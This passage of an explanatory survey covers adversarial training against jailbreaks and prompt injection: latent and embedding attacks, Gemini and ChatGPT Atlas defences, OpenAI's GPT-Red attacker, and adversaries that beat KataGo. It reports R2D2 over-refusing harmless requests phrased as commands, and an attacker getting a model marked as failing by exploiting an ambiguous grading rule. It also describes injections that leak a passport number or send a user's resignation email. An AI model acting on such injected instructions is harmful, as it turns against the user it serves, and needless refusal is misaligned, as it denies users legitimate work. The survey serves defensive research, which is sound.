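Sheshadri and colleagues' method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the numbers computed inside the network, called activations, in four layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit. They theorized that activations represent more abstract features than the input does. Combined with embedding attacks, the method took nine times as many passes as refusal training without attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same multiple for ten-step adversarial training of image classifiers.

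By the same count, R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training and 729 times as many as the latent method. The difference in GPU-hours was only about 36-fold, so counting passes exaggerates the practical saving.

More recent work still tries to avoid searching through text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) says that text attacks require a lot of computation and presents embedding attacks as the main way to reduce it. MixAT, a 2025 method, adds some text attacks to embedding attacks and takes about as long as CAT and CAPO, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

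### What robustness does to helpfulness

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. The training used only one of these attack types, direct requests.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
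| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus an optimised suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model lost little helpfulness. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues nonetheless found ways to jailbreak it by hand.

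R2D2 lost more helpfulness than the usual tests showed. Mazeika and colleagues reported a conversation score of 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues then found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests phrased as commands, the form of the harmful requests in its training data. The model had partly learned to recognise this style of writing instead of harm, so it would refuse to tell a story, for example, but answer some harmful requests if the user asked politely.

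### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

R2D2 worked best against the kind of attack used in its training. Optimised suffixes succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2 and 30.2% against the next most robust model. It improved less against attacks that work differently, such as having another language model rewrite the request. In Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, rewriting succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against a comparable model trained with CAT.

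Training on embedding attacks therefore seems to give broader protection, though not consistently. Rewriting still often defeated two of the other models trained with CAT. CAPO stopped every attack on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, but the test had only 40 harmful requests, so the result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

It is not obvious why training on small changes to embeddings should help against whole new sentences. The embedding attacks do matter, since Xhonneux and colleagues saw no gain in robustness when they ran CAPO without them. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models.

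*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, but for a simplified model with linear embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* summarises a related result that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. Ignoring constants, training on 20-token suffixes would help against 400-token ones. The result covers longer attacks of the same kind, but not attacks of a different kind.

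### Old attacks and new ones on Gemini

Assistants that read email and webpages also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. Automated attacks produced thousands of successful injections against simulated conversations. The developers then generated safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept those in which the model did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used adversarial training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour.

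The training data included attacks through an email tool but none through a calendar tool. The table shows how often new attacks, optimised against each model, obtained a user's passport number. TAP and Actor Critic generate attacks in ordinary language, while beam search generates random-looking tokens.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
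|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Protection against beam search's random-looking text carried over to the new tool, the calendar, much better than protection against TAP's persuasive language. Average attack success fell by 47 percentage points for both tools, but most of the calendar's improvement came from beam search, and TAP still succeeded almost every time.

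Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools left out of training, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The developers acknowledge that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness. An external safeguard, a warning added to the prompt, helped more against TAP in the calendar scenario, cutting its success rate against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%.

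### A continuing loop of attack and retraining

Developers now treat adversarial training as something to repeat, much like the continual updates for image classifiers in an earlier section. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for an agent that reads webpages and acts in the user's browser:

1. A language model, trained with reinforcement learning to find attacks, proposes an injection.
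2. A simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its reasoning, and the attacking model revises the injection. This can happen several times.
3. OpenAI trains the agent on attacks that currently succeed and releases the new version.
4. The findings also guide changes to monitoring and other safeguards, and OpenAI can feed techniques from real attacks back into the search.

In one attack found this way, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025, but its announcement gives no success rates from before or after the retraining. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

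*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a much larger version of the attacking model, trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned them for resisting attacks and finishing the user's task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against a varied group forced it to search for each defender's particular weaknesses.

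Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Searching for attacks can therefore take as much computation as a major part of building the model it protects, although a developer can use the same attacker on several models.

GPT-Red's perturbation set limits where an attacker may write, not how much it may change. The attacker can usually edit one tool's response or a few unprotected files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. This restriction also makes the right answer clearer than for jailbreaks, because the model should carry out the user's request regardless of the injected text.

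Automatic grading can still go wrong. In a related exercise, a model had instructions not to use emojis or symbols, and an attacker got it marked as failing by asking for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say their attacking models often use ambiguous cases like this.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every task in agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests.

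GPT-5.6 did better in other tests. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts in scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, and none of the contest's recorded human attacks worked. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, and that ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

These are strong results against a capable attacker. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of the contest scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. But GPT-Red finished training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6. It could revise an attack after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, but its weights had not adapted to that model. It is an imperfect attack oracle in the sense of Montasser and colleagues, so its failures do not rule out successful attacks by others. GPT-Red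 also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

OpenAI reports that each of its releases has been more robust than the last, but this isn't true of every developer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals. With two types of jailbreak, the success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Disguising the request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. The study compares finished models, so it cannot show how much adversarial training contributed to their robustness.

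### Go: an attacker limited to legal moves

In Go, the rules define exactly what an attacker may do and the final score shows who won, so a failure of adversarial training can't be due to a poorly chosen norm or a wrong label. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. An earlier team had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, although it would lose to amateurs. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat, which an amateur can easily avoid.

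Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to a small share of its training games.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary. After each round, they trained the adversary to beat the updated KataGo.
- They also trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the network design was to blame.

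They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The "Search" column shows how many steps the defended program looks ahead before each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 steps. The last column compares total training computation, including what was used to train the earlier adversary from which each new one started.

| Defence | Search | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation as a share of the defended program's |
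|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the last row, the adversary's compute looks high relative to the transformer's because the transformer had relatively little training and the adversary's total includes its earlier training. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, fewer than the 563 spent on the transformer.

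Adversarial training defended KataGo well against fixed attacks. In February 2024, its developer began training it on positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December version. By May, the adversaries' win rates had fallen from 91% to 0% and from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older adversary using 293 GPU-days of computation, less than 1% of the May version's training computation. The adapted adversary won 75% of games against the May version at 4,096 search visits.

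Most of the computation in the nine rounds went into training the adversaries, which took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 used to train the defender. The defender quickly learned to win over 95% of games against each adversary at moderate search, but the next adversary usually found another version of the ring attack. A person would see these as the same trick with differently shaped groups of stones, but the network seems to have learned the shapes one by one instead of the general rule.

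Training did make attacks harder. At a search of 4,096, two adversaries trained outside the nine rounds won only 4% and 5% of games against the final defender, although the last adversary from the rounds won 59%. Training also weakened the defender's ordinary play. At the same search level, it lost 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it had started from.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, since defending against each known attack takes little compute. To build that collection, they suggest speeding up the search for new attacks, for instance with latent adversarial training.
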